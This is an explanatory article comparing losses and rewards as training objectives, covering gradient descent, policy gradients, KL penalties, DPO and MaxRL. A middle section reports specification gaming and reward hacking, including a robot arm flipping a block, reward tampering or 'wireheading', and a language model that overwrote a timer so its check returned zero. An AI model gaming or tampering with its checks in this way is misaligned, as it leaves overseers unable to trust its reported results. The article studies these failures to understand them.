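# Minimising a Loss and Maximising a Reward as Training Objectives

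## Training objectives and the goals they stand for

In machine learning, an objective function is the number that training minimises or maximises. The behaviour of the model being trained, usually a neural network, depends on many internal numbers called parameters. A program runs the model, computes the objective from the result, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the objective, and repeats this, often millions of times. The objective is called a loss if it measures how bad an output is and training lowers it, and a reward if it scores an output or action the system itself produced and training raises it.

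Rudner and Toner (2021) write in an endnote to *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, that the terms objective, cost, loss and reward function are "all roughly equivalent", though each is used in a slightly different setting. They add that designers generally maximise a reward function and minimise the others. The terms are equivalent in the sense that a minus sign turns a function to be maximised into one to be minimised, and vice versa. Most of the brief, though, discusses systems that scored well on their objective but failed to do what its designers wanted, with examples from both kinds of training. This raises the question of which failures are related to the choice between a loss and a reward, and which would have happened either way because the objective was only a stand-in for what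 somebody wanted.

### How training changes a model

Gradient descent is the usual way to optimise an objective. For each parameter, the program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by *w*. If *w* is currently 1 and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A common loss is the square of the error, here 16. The slope of the loss at this point is −16, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to *w*. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. More such steps bring *w* towards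 3, where the loss is zero.

To increase an objective, the program steps up the slope instead of down, which is called gradient ascent. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and their objectives have far less regular surfaces, but each step has this form.

### Fixed answers and graded attempts

Supervised training uses a fixed set of inputs paired with the right answers, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Rudner and Toner give the example of CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A model learns to find the traffic lights by training on old puzzles with known solutions, which lowers its chance of mislabelling a tile.

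Reinforcement learning (RL) has no answer sheet. The model produces an answer or an action, a person or a program grades it, and training raises the probability of whatever earned more. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the policy, and in modern systems the policy is the neural network itself. Because a policy deals in probabilities, training raises the *expected* reward, which is the average over everything the policy might do, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

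J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · r(a)

Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ(a) for the probability the policy gives action a, and r(a) for the reward a earns. If a policy gets a sum right 30% of the time, and the grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.3. Training can increase it to 0.8 only by raising the probability of a right answer to 80%, because the points are fixed.

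Many tasks run over several steps, and the objective is then to maximise the expected total reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small grid in which an agent (a system that takes actions) pushes rocks and diamonds. At every step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The correct next move is not specified, so the agent learns by acting which moves lead to a good total. The experience it learns from changes as its policy changes. Training on samples from the current version of the model is called on-policy training.

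A large language model usually goes through both kinds of training. In pretraining, which comes first, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which may be a word or only a piece of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Fine-tuning on examples typically keeps this loss but replaces the text with a much smaller collection of the kind of answers the developers want.

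In the next stage, RL, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grades may come from people. Asking a person about every answer would take too long, so developers usually collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model learns by minimising a loss, and its predictions then serve as the reward in RL. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes RL from human feedback and related methods as central to steering language models towards behaviour that people prefer. The grades may also come from a program, such as one that runs code against a set of tests. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in November 2025 that developers of the leading language models had increasingly turned to RL for complex tasks in areas like software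 development.

Developers often add a brake to this last stage, a penalty for drifting too far from the model that RL started with. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms, using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the old model answered a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the new one answers "yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Two identical distributions give zero. (Swapping the old model and the new one in the formula gives 0.51, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense.)

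A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of that number from the reward. If "yes" earns one point, "no" earns none, and the multiple is 0.5, the policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. A policy that always answers "yes" gets the full point, but its KL divergence is 0.69 nats, so the penalty reduces its score to 0.65, below that of the 90% policy.

### Three levels of specification

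The discussion so far has taken the objective as given, but someone had to choose it. Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that has to move a mug to distinguish three things that people easily confuse when they talk about what a system is "for".

The *ideal specification* is everything the designer wants, in this case moving the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. It is hypothetical in that nobody needs to have written it down. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, which could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does in the real world. The robot could score well on the formula and still crack the mug by setting it down hard, because the formula has no term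 for cracks. DeepMind researchers had already described the same three levels as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour, in a passage that Analytics India Magazine reproduces.

The formula is a proxy, a measurable objective used in training in place of the intended goal. Rudner and Toner regard this substitution as normal in machine learning, because complex wishes are hard to express as simple equations, some goals take so many decisions to reach that they are hard to learn even when they are easy to state, and a system may encounter situations its designer never thought of. They argue that the field has made much of its progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find, and both of their examples are losses. In image classification, the proxy for classifying any image correctly is making few mistakes on a given set of labelled images. Language models are trained to predict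 the next word as a proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt, which Rudner and Toner call powerful but far from perfect.

Minimising a loss can also fail to achieve the intended goal. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The goal was to rate strong candidates highly, but the proxy was similarity to past hires. Since Amazon's past hiring had favoured men, the model learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It's unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice. The failure came from fitting examples that reflected the wrong goal, rather than from an agent searching for a loophole.

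Rudner and Toner treat specification as only one part of safety. A system that does exactly what its designer wants can still do harm if the designer is malicious or careless, and systems also fail for reasons unrelated to their objectives.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome the designer intended. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The best-known example is a boat-racing agent that circled for points without finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues note that such results are good news for someone developing RL algorithms, because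 the algorithm found a clever way to do what the reward specified. The fault lies in the specification, and a better algorithm may make the problem worse by finding solutions that a weaker one would have missed.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts these cases by what needs to be fixed. The Lego reward was wrong, so the remedy is to revise it. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. That behaviour came from a bug in the simulator, so the remedy is to fix the bug. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

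Reward hacking, in the narrower sense, is specification gaming where the written objective is a reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave a first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The wider sense also includes tampering with the mechanism that delivers the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term in this wider sense, with hypothetical examples of both behaviours. An office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes makes messes to clean, which is gaming. A board-game player interferes with the sensor counting its score, which is tampering, or "wireheading".

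Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives. They define tampering as improper influence on the process that produces the observed reward, whether on the reward function itself or on the information fed into it. Alex Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that using one name for both gaming and tampering misleads people, and that almost everything observed in language models so far is gaming. A commenter there described a model that was instructed to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter doubted that the distinction was a natural one. It is hard to apply in cases like this, where the timer could be seen as part of the task or part of the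 reward mechanism, though it remains clear in more extreme cases.

Usage also varies on whether "reward hacking" must involve a training reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follows common usage in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and applies the term to any cheating on a task, though it notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training and uses "specification gaming" once a model is in use. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a similar distinction and adds that either behaviour can occur without the other. A flawed reward can teach a model flattery, which is not cheating on any set task, and a model can learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking, without any flawed reward.

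The word "reward" may be too narrow. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that reward hacking does not require RL, only that one measure is used as a proxy for another. Rogero's example is a set of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans by supervised learning, which minimises a loss. The models picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* acknowledges that one could read an implicit reward into any training process, including pretraining, but says this seems unnatural and unhelpfully broad.

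There are three competing views of these objectives. On the first, a loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so the choice between them is only one of notation. On the second, fitting given data and maximising a score are different kinds of training, even though a loss can be rewritten as a reward. On the third, any written objective is a proxy that is expected to diverge from the goal when training optimises it hard enough.

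Researchers disagree about four questions. The first is when changing the sign, offset or scale of an objective alters what a model learns. The second is how the gap between proxy and goal grows as optimisation continues, and whether it grows differently under rewards and losses. The third is whether a system trained on a reward comes to pursue the reward itself. The fourth is whether a better objective closes the gap or leaves a smaller one that stronger optimisation can still exploit.

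## The view that a loss is a reward with the sign reversed

If L is a loss, then −L is a reward, and the parameters that minimise L also maximise −L. Suppose three settings of a model's parameters have losses of 5, 2 and 3. Their rewards are −5, −2 and −3, so the second setting has both the lowest loss and the highest reward. Multiplying the rewards by ten and adding seven gives −43, −13 and −23, and the second setting still has the highest reward. The same is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant, because neither changes the order of the rewards.

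The training steps match as well as the end point. In the earlier example of a model with one parameter, stepping down a slope of −16 added 0.8 to the parameter. The slope of the negated loss is +16, and stepping up it adds the same 0.8. Adding a constant doesn't change the slope, and a multiplier scales every slope by the same factor, which amounts to changing the step size. Randomness in the reward doesn't affect this, because the average of a·r + b is a times the average of r, plus b. The rule is exact for a single answer with a single score, but there are exceptions, such as tasks whose length depends on what the agent does.

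### Loss, cost and reward

The words "loss" and "reward" come from different fields. Abraham Wald made "loss" a central term of statistics. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, he pointed out in a 1939 paper that the two major problems of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, were special cases of one decision problem, and he defined loss functions for it. Such a loss function gives the harm done by each possible decision in each possible state of the world.

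Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, minimise a cost, while RL researchers maximise a reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that control engineers tend to assume costs are positive because they usually aim to reach a target state where the cost is zero. The paper also compares the two conventions for a task with many steps. If each step's reward is minus its cost, the expected total cost is minus the expected total reward.

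Textbooks treat a reward as a cost with the sign reversed. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a glossary for readers who know only one of the two vocabularies, and it defines the reward of a stage as the opposite of its cost. A course text, *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), calls the two "trivially equivalent". *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves the equivalence for any objective that is linear in the step-by-step costs, which covers total cost, long-run average cost and discounted cost (where later steps count for less). It objects to reward on practical grounds, because thinking in terms of a biological motivator tempts designers to invent scores that "motivate" a robot to act in ways they have already imagined. Designers could make the same mistake with a cost, but the choice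 of word may still affect the objective they write.

### The policy gradient as a weighted supervised step

The standard derivation of the policy gradient, the slope of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, deals with two problems that make RL look different from supervised training. RL has no given answer to compare the output with, and a grader's scores have no slope for an optimiser to follow.

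Expected reward is J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · r(a). The reward of a given answer doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities have slopes:

∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π_θ(a)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient. This sum runs over every answer the model could possibly write, which is far too many to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

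∇J = Σ π_θ(a) · r(a) · ∇log π_θ(a)

which is an average over the model's own answers, weighted by how often it gives them. A program can estimate an average by sampling. It lets the model write an answer, finds the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more probable, and multiplies that direction by the reward. Only the value of the reward enters the formula, so it doesn't matter how the grader arrived at it. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

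A supervised step lowers the loss −log π_θ(y) on a given answer y by moving along ∇log π_θ(y). A REINFORCE step is the same step on an answer the model wrote itself, multiplied by the answer's reward. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, REINFORCE treats the right answers as training examples and ignores the rest. Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the examples. They also point out that if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce a right answer, there is nothing to fine-tune on, and no refinement of the algorithm solves that problem.

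To illustrate the formula, suppose a model faces one question and has one parameter z, called a logit, which sets its probability of answering correctly to p = 1/(1 + e^−z). As z increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p) and log p rises at the rate 1 − p. If p is 0.2, one attempt in five is correct, earns a reward of 1, and contributes 1 × 0.8 to the gradient. The other attempts contribute nothing, so the average is 0.16. Differentiating p directly gives 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16.

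Developers usually subtract the average reward before multiplying, because this makes the estimate less noisy. In this example, a right answer's reward becomes 0.8 and a wrong answer's becomes −0.2. A right answer contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The log-probability of a wrong answer falls at a rate of 0.2 as z grows, so a wrong answer contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, which is again 0.16. Subtracting the same constant from every reward has changed the individual steps but not their average.

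### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The algebra also runs the other way. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a demonstration y* and rewrite its step as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log π_θ(y*) = Σ π_θ(y) · [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] / π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)

This has the form of REINFORCE. The implicit reward is zero for every answer except an exact copy of the demonstration, where it is one divided by the probability the model gave that copy. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.01, it will produce it about once in a hundred attempts and receive a reward of 100 each time, so the average update equals one ordinary supervised step. Nobody trains this way, because the demonstration is already available. The rewriting only shows which reward the supervised loss corresponds to.

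Wu and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corresponds to maximising a bad reward. Dividing by the probability produces very large steps on demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability, and they blame this for SFT's tendency to overfit. They propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss by the model's probability of the demonstration, treated as a constant. Because π · ∇log π = ∇π, the step on a whole answer then follows the gradient of its probability instead of its log-probability. In practice, they apply the correction token by token for numerical stability. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on 100,000 worked maths problems. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT.

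The remedy doesn't always work. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three medical benchmarks from 31.4% to 33.4%, but DFT lowered it to 29.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to drift, in which demonstrations that are already probable get more weight and so become more probable still, and the model concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. Adding a KL penalty to DFT raised the average to 42.0%. With 100,000 medical questions, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning, by 38.1% to 35.7%.

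All of these methods minimise a loss on the same kind of fixed data. The large differences between them come from how the loss weights each example.

### Probability, logarithm and arcsine

Davis and Recht carry out the same analysis for RL with right-or-wrong rewards. They show that several popular algorithms raise the average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of a correct answer and h is an increasing function. The algorithms differ in how they weight the sampled answers, and the weighting determines h.

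REINFORCE gives every right answer a weight of one, which makes h(p) = p. Rejection sampling keeps drawing answers until it has some right ones, then fine-tunes on those alone. In the example with one logit, every retained answer contributes 0.8, so the average is 0.8, the slope of log p, instead of 0.16. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for training models to reason, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. For a reward of one or zero, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.4 when p is 0.2. Dividing 0.16 by 0.4 gives 0.4, the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The match is exact only for very large groups but close for realistic ones.

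| Function raised | Algorithm | Gradient at p = 0.01 | Gradient at p = 0.2 | Gradient at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | REINFORCE | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 0.0099 |
| log p | Rejection sampling | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 2 arcsin √p | GRPO | 0.0995 | 0.4 | 0.0995 |

Every entry is positive, so for a single question all three algorithms push the parameter in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Compared with REINFORCE, using log p makes the step 5 times larger at p = 0.2 and 100 times larger at p = 0.01, while GRPO makes it 2.5 and about 10 times larger. When a model trains on many questions at once, these factors determine how much each question contributes to the combined step. Log p gives extra weight to hard questions, while GRPO gives extra weight both to hard questions and to those the model almost always gets right.

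Despite this, Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer one function h to another, or to p itself. If the model is flexible enough and training finds the true optimum, every increasing h gives the same result, with all the probability on correct answers. They compare the choice to the one between the logistic loss and the hinge loss in classification. Those losses penalise errors on different scales but yield comparable classifiers when there is enough data. They admit, though, that the practical effects of choosing h are hard to guess when there are many questions.

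The choice between maximising p, the probability of a correct answer, and maximising log p matters when a model can't get everything right. For example, one model might answer each of two questions correctly half the time, while another answers the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 20%. The second model has the higher average p (0.55 against 0.5), but the first has the higher average log p (−0.69 against −0.86). Someone who trained one model to maximise reward and another to minimise a logarithmic loss could see this difference and attribute it to using a reward or a loss, although either objective can be written as a reward or a loss.

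The choice of objective also affects how fast a model learns. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, study a family of objectives that runs from 1 − p to −log p. They write all of them as losses, so maximising expected reward becomes minimising 1 − p. They prove that when a model starts with a small success probability p₀, the time it needs to rise from that low start grows like 1/p₀ under expected reward but only like log(1/p₀) under the logarithm. In the one-logit example with very small steps, going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 108 units of training time when maximising p and 5.6 when maximising log p. Starting from 0.001, the figures are about 1,013 and 7.9.

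The faster objective also learns wrong labels faster. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, accuracy fell by six to seven points under the pure logarithm and by less than one point under an objective three quarters of the way from expected reward to the logarithm. They use this to explain why developers run supervised fine-tuning before RL. In their account, the logarithm gets the model started, and expected reward then stops it from fitting the remaining label errors.

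### Reward with a KL penalty

Adding the KL penalty to the reward gives an objective with an exact solution. Let π₀ be the starting policy and β the multiple of the KL divergence that training subtracts. The objective is

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Writing r(a) as β · log e^(r(a)/β) lets the two sums merge into one:

−β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / (π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β)) )

Multiplying each original probability π₀(a) by e^(r(a)/β) and dividing by the sum of the results, Z, gives the distribution π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*.

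In the earlier yes-or-no example, the policy that answered "yes" 90% of the time scored about 0.716. With β at 0.5, the formula gives "yes" a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and "no" a weight of 0.5, so the best policy answers "yes" 88% of the time and scores 0.717.

The derivation supports a strong form of the sign-reversal view. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same problem as minimising the mismatch between the model and a target distribution, and the reward's only role is to determine that target.

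Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to remove RL from training on human preferences. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also needs no separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(a) = β · log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β · log Z

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Z is the difficulty, because computing it means summing over all possible answers. But the standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only differences between rewards. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Both answers respond to the same question and share the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where w is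 the answer people preferred and l the one they rejected:

−log σ( β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

This is an ordinary classification loss. It is low when the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. In the yes-or-no example, a reward gap of one point means people choose "yes" in 73% of comparisons. The policy that answers "yes" 88% of the time has an implied reward gap of 0.5 × (log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)), which is also one point. It therefore predicts the same 73%, and no other policy has a lower average loss. Minimising the DPO loss leads to the same policy as maximising the penalised reward.

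Rafailov and colleagues also prove a version of the rule about constants. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the question, they produce the same preferences and the same best policy.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RL algorithm. On summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward directly. The largest models had six billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether overoptimisation had caused a slight late decline in one DPO run.

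DPO and PPO have the same optimum, but in the film-review experiment one got closer to it than the other. Equivalent objectives lead to the same result under perfect optimisation, and real training runs stop short of that. The form of the loss also matters. A simpler version, which raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting, could make the model degenerate.

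### One objective for data and rewards

Work from 2026 goes further and trains on graded attempts with the loss used in pretraining. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

In the series for log p, each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term leaves p − 1, which is expected reward minus a constant. Ordinary RL therefore maximises a first-order approximation to log p, the function that supervised training uses. The approximation is good when p is near one and poor when p is small. At p = 0.2, the first term is −0.8 and the full series is −1.61.

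Their method, MaxRL, recovers more of the series by changing one line of code. REINFORCE adds up the steps from the right answers and divides by the number of attempts, while MaxRL divides by the number of right answers. With N attempts per question, the average step follows the first N terms of the series, so more attempts bring the objective itself closer to the logarithm. For a question with p = 0.01 and 16 attempts, MaxRL weights the question about 15 times as heavily as expected reward does, compared with 100 times for the logarithm.

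Tajwar and colleagues' most telling experiment uses image classification, where a network can be trained with either a loss or a reward. They trained the same type of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the usual supervised loss, with REINFORCE, and with MaxRL. The reward was one for the correct label and zero for any other. The supervised loss worked as expected, but REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with 1,024 attempts per image. MaxRL learned from the same kind of sampled attempts and the same rewards, and with enough attempts it closely followed the supervised run. This shows that REINFORCE failed because its objective lacks the logarithm, not because it used a reward.

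MaxRL also did well where no supervised loss is available. In a maze task with a million training mazes, it did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, did with 128. When the model trained for up to 50 passes on a small set of school maths problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Depending on the model and benchmark, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same chance of at least one right answer, so MaxRL is useful when a checker can pick that answer out. The published method handles only right-or-wrong rewards.

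*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses MaxRL to put all the stages of training under one loss. Every example is a sequence of tokens with a weight on each token, and the loss is the weighted negative log probability. In pretraining text, every token has a weight of one. In a demonstration, the answer tokens have a weight of one and the question tokens have a weight of zero. The model's own attempts have a weight of zero if they are wrong, and if they are right, one divided by the fraction of attempts at that question that succeeded. A single trainer can then draw all three kinds of example from the same pool in any proportion, so the usual sequence of stages is one of many possible schedules.

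The framework also covers ordinary REINFORCE. Like MaxRL, REINFORCE fits the model to its own correct answers, but it weights each question by the model's current probability of success. Song and colleagues also extend the framework to graded rewards between zero and one.

Song and colleagues first tested the shared loss on a model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch and then on logic puzzles. The best mixed schedules solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, including puzzles larger than any in training, although staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets. They then trained a model with 760 million parameters on maths by RL while also showing it a small share of earlier training text. Maths accuracy stayed about the same and coding accuracy fell, but after later RL on coding, all the mixed models were more accurate than the staged one. With 2% of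 earlier text in the mix, REINFORCE gave higher maths accuracy than MaxRL, while MaxRL was more likely to find at least one right answer in several attempts. The models were small and mostly learned one RL task at a time, and no mixture was best for everything, but the experiments show that the shared loss works in training as well as in algebra.

### Where this view locates failures

If a loss is a reward with its sign reversed, reversing the sign can neither cause a failure nor fix one. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block was maximising the height of the block's bottom face. The same objective could have been written as a loss, the distance by which the face falls short of some fixed height, and flipping the block would have reduced that loss too. Amazon's résumé tool learned a bias against women while minimising a loss. Wu and colleagues' rewriting turns that loss into a reward for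 reproducing Amazon's past judgements, and a model that maximised this reward would have learned the same bias.

Getting a different result in either case requires a different function. For the arm, the function could check whether the red block is resting on the blue one. For the résumés, it would need labels that come from something other than past hiring. Choosing between p and log p is also a choice of function, but a narrower one. It affects how quickly a model learns, which questions training emphasises and how readily the model learns wrong labels, but not whether the answers the grader marks as right are the ones anyone wanted.

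## The view that fitting data and maximising a score are different kinds of training

Reversing the sign of the usual loss gives a reward, but not the one developers usually train with. In pretraining, a language model minimises −log π(y) on text that people have written. In RL, it maximises r(y) on text it has produced itself. People who hold this view accept that the change of sign makes no difference, but think the differences in function and data affect what kind of system training produces.

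### Where the examples come from

Supervised data exist before training starts, while in RL the examples change as the policy changes. This difference has large consequences, though Davis and Recht's comparison of RL to supervised learning on the model's own outputs makes it sound small.

Suppose a dataset contains the same question many times, with the answer "A" in 70% of the copies and "B" in 30%, but the model has drifted to giving B a probability of only 0.1%. B is still the target in 30% of the supervised examples, each with a loss of 6.9 nats, so supervised training quickly pushes its probability back up. In RL, the grader scores B only when the model writes it, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. RL can therefore almost entirely miss a good answer if the model rarely gives it.

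RL can also find answers that are not in any dataset. It raises the probability of anything the grader scores highly, including behaviour that nobody thought to demonstrate or forbid. A person demonstrating how to stack Lego blocks would not have flipped the red one over, so a robot arm trained on demonstrations would have had no example of that trick to copy. Whether supervised training is harder to game in practice is a separate empirical question.

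### Matching and maximising

The two functions differ on the same 70/30 question. If the model gives A probability q, its average log loss on the dataset is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). If it instead earns one point whenever its sampled answer matches a randomly chosen copy, its expected reward is its accuracy, 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

| Probability given to A | Average log loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
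| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If 70% of the examples are A and the rest are B, raising the probability of A above 0.7 increases the loss on the B examples by more than it reduces the loss on the A examples. Accuracy rises in a straight line with the probability of A, so it is highest when the model always answers A.

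Statisticians describe this difference in terms of scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Log loss is strictly proper. So is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If A has a 70% chance, this difference averages 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Accuracy is not proper, because a forecaster who believes A has a 70% chance does best by acting as if A were certain.

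This does not depend on whether the objective is a loss or a reward. A forecaster's reward of ln q if A occurs and ln(1 − q) if B occurs is highest at 0.7, while a loss of one point for every wrong answer is lowest at 1.

Davis and Recht's result that every increasing function of p has the same optimum assumes that each question has a fixed set of correct answers. It doesn't apply to this example, where the answer varies between copies of the question and p and log p have different optima. Even with a fixed set, the reward doesn't determine how to divide probability among several correct answers. If A and B are both correct, a model that always gives A gets the same reward as one that gives each half the time. Davis and Recht note that the logarithmic objective can't naturally be read as maximum likelihood, the usual principle for fitting a model to data, unless a question has only one correct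 answer.

### Distribution collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley apply this distinction to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). If one text has the highest reward, the best policy under plain RL is to write that text every time, which they call distribution collapse. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, models trained to maximise reward became less fluent, less varied or more repetitive.

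In their view, a better reward would not prevent collapse. Even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, maximising it would produce a model that writes only the top-scoring text, which nobody wants. They therefore treat collapse as distinct from reward misspecification. One could reply that the reward did leave something out if variety was part of the intended goal, but no fixed score for single texts can measure variety, because it is a property of the whole distribution.

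Korbak and colleagues argue that the full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the best output. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable translation is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. The best policy under this penalty is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In their reading, the starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief.

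The sign-reversal view takes this algebra as evidence that maximising reward and minimising a mismatch are the same problem. Korbak and colleagues instead point out that the penalised objective is an expected reward only if one redefines the reward as r(a) − β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which depends on the policy itself. An answer is then worth less the more often the model gives it, unlike points in a game, which normally keep their value however often a player earns them. At the best policy in the earlier yes-or-no example, which answers "yes" 88% of the time, both answers are worth 0.717, so the model gains nothing by shifting further towards "yes".

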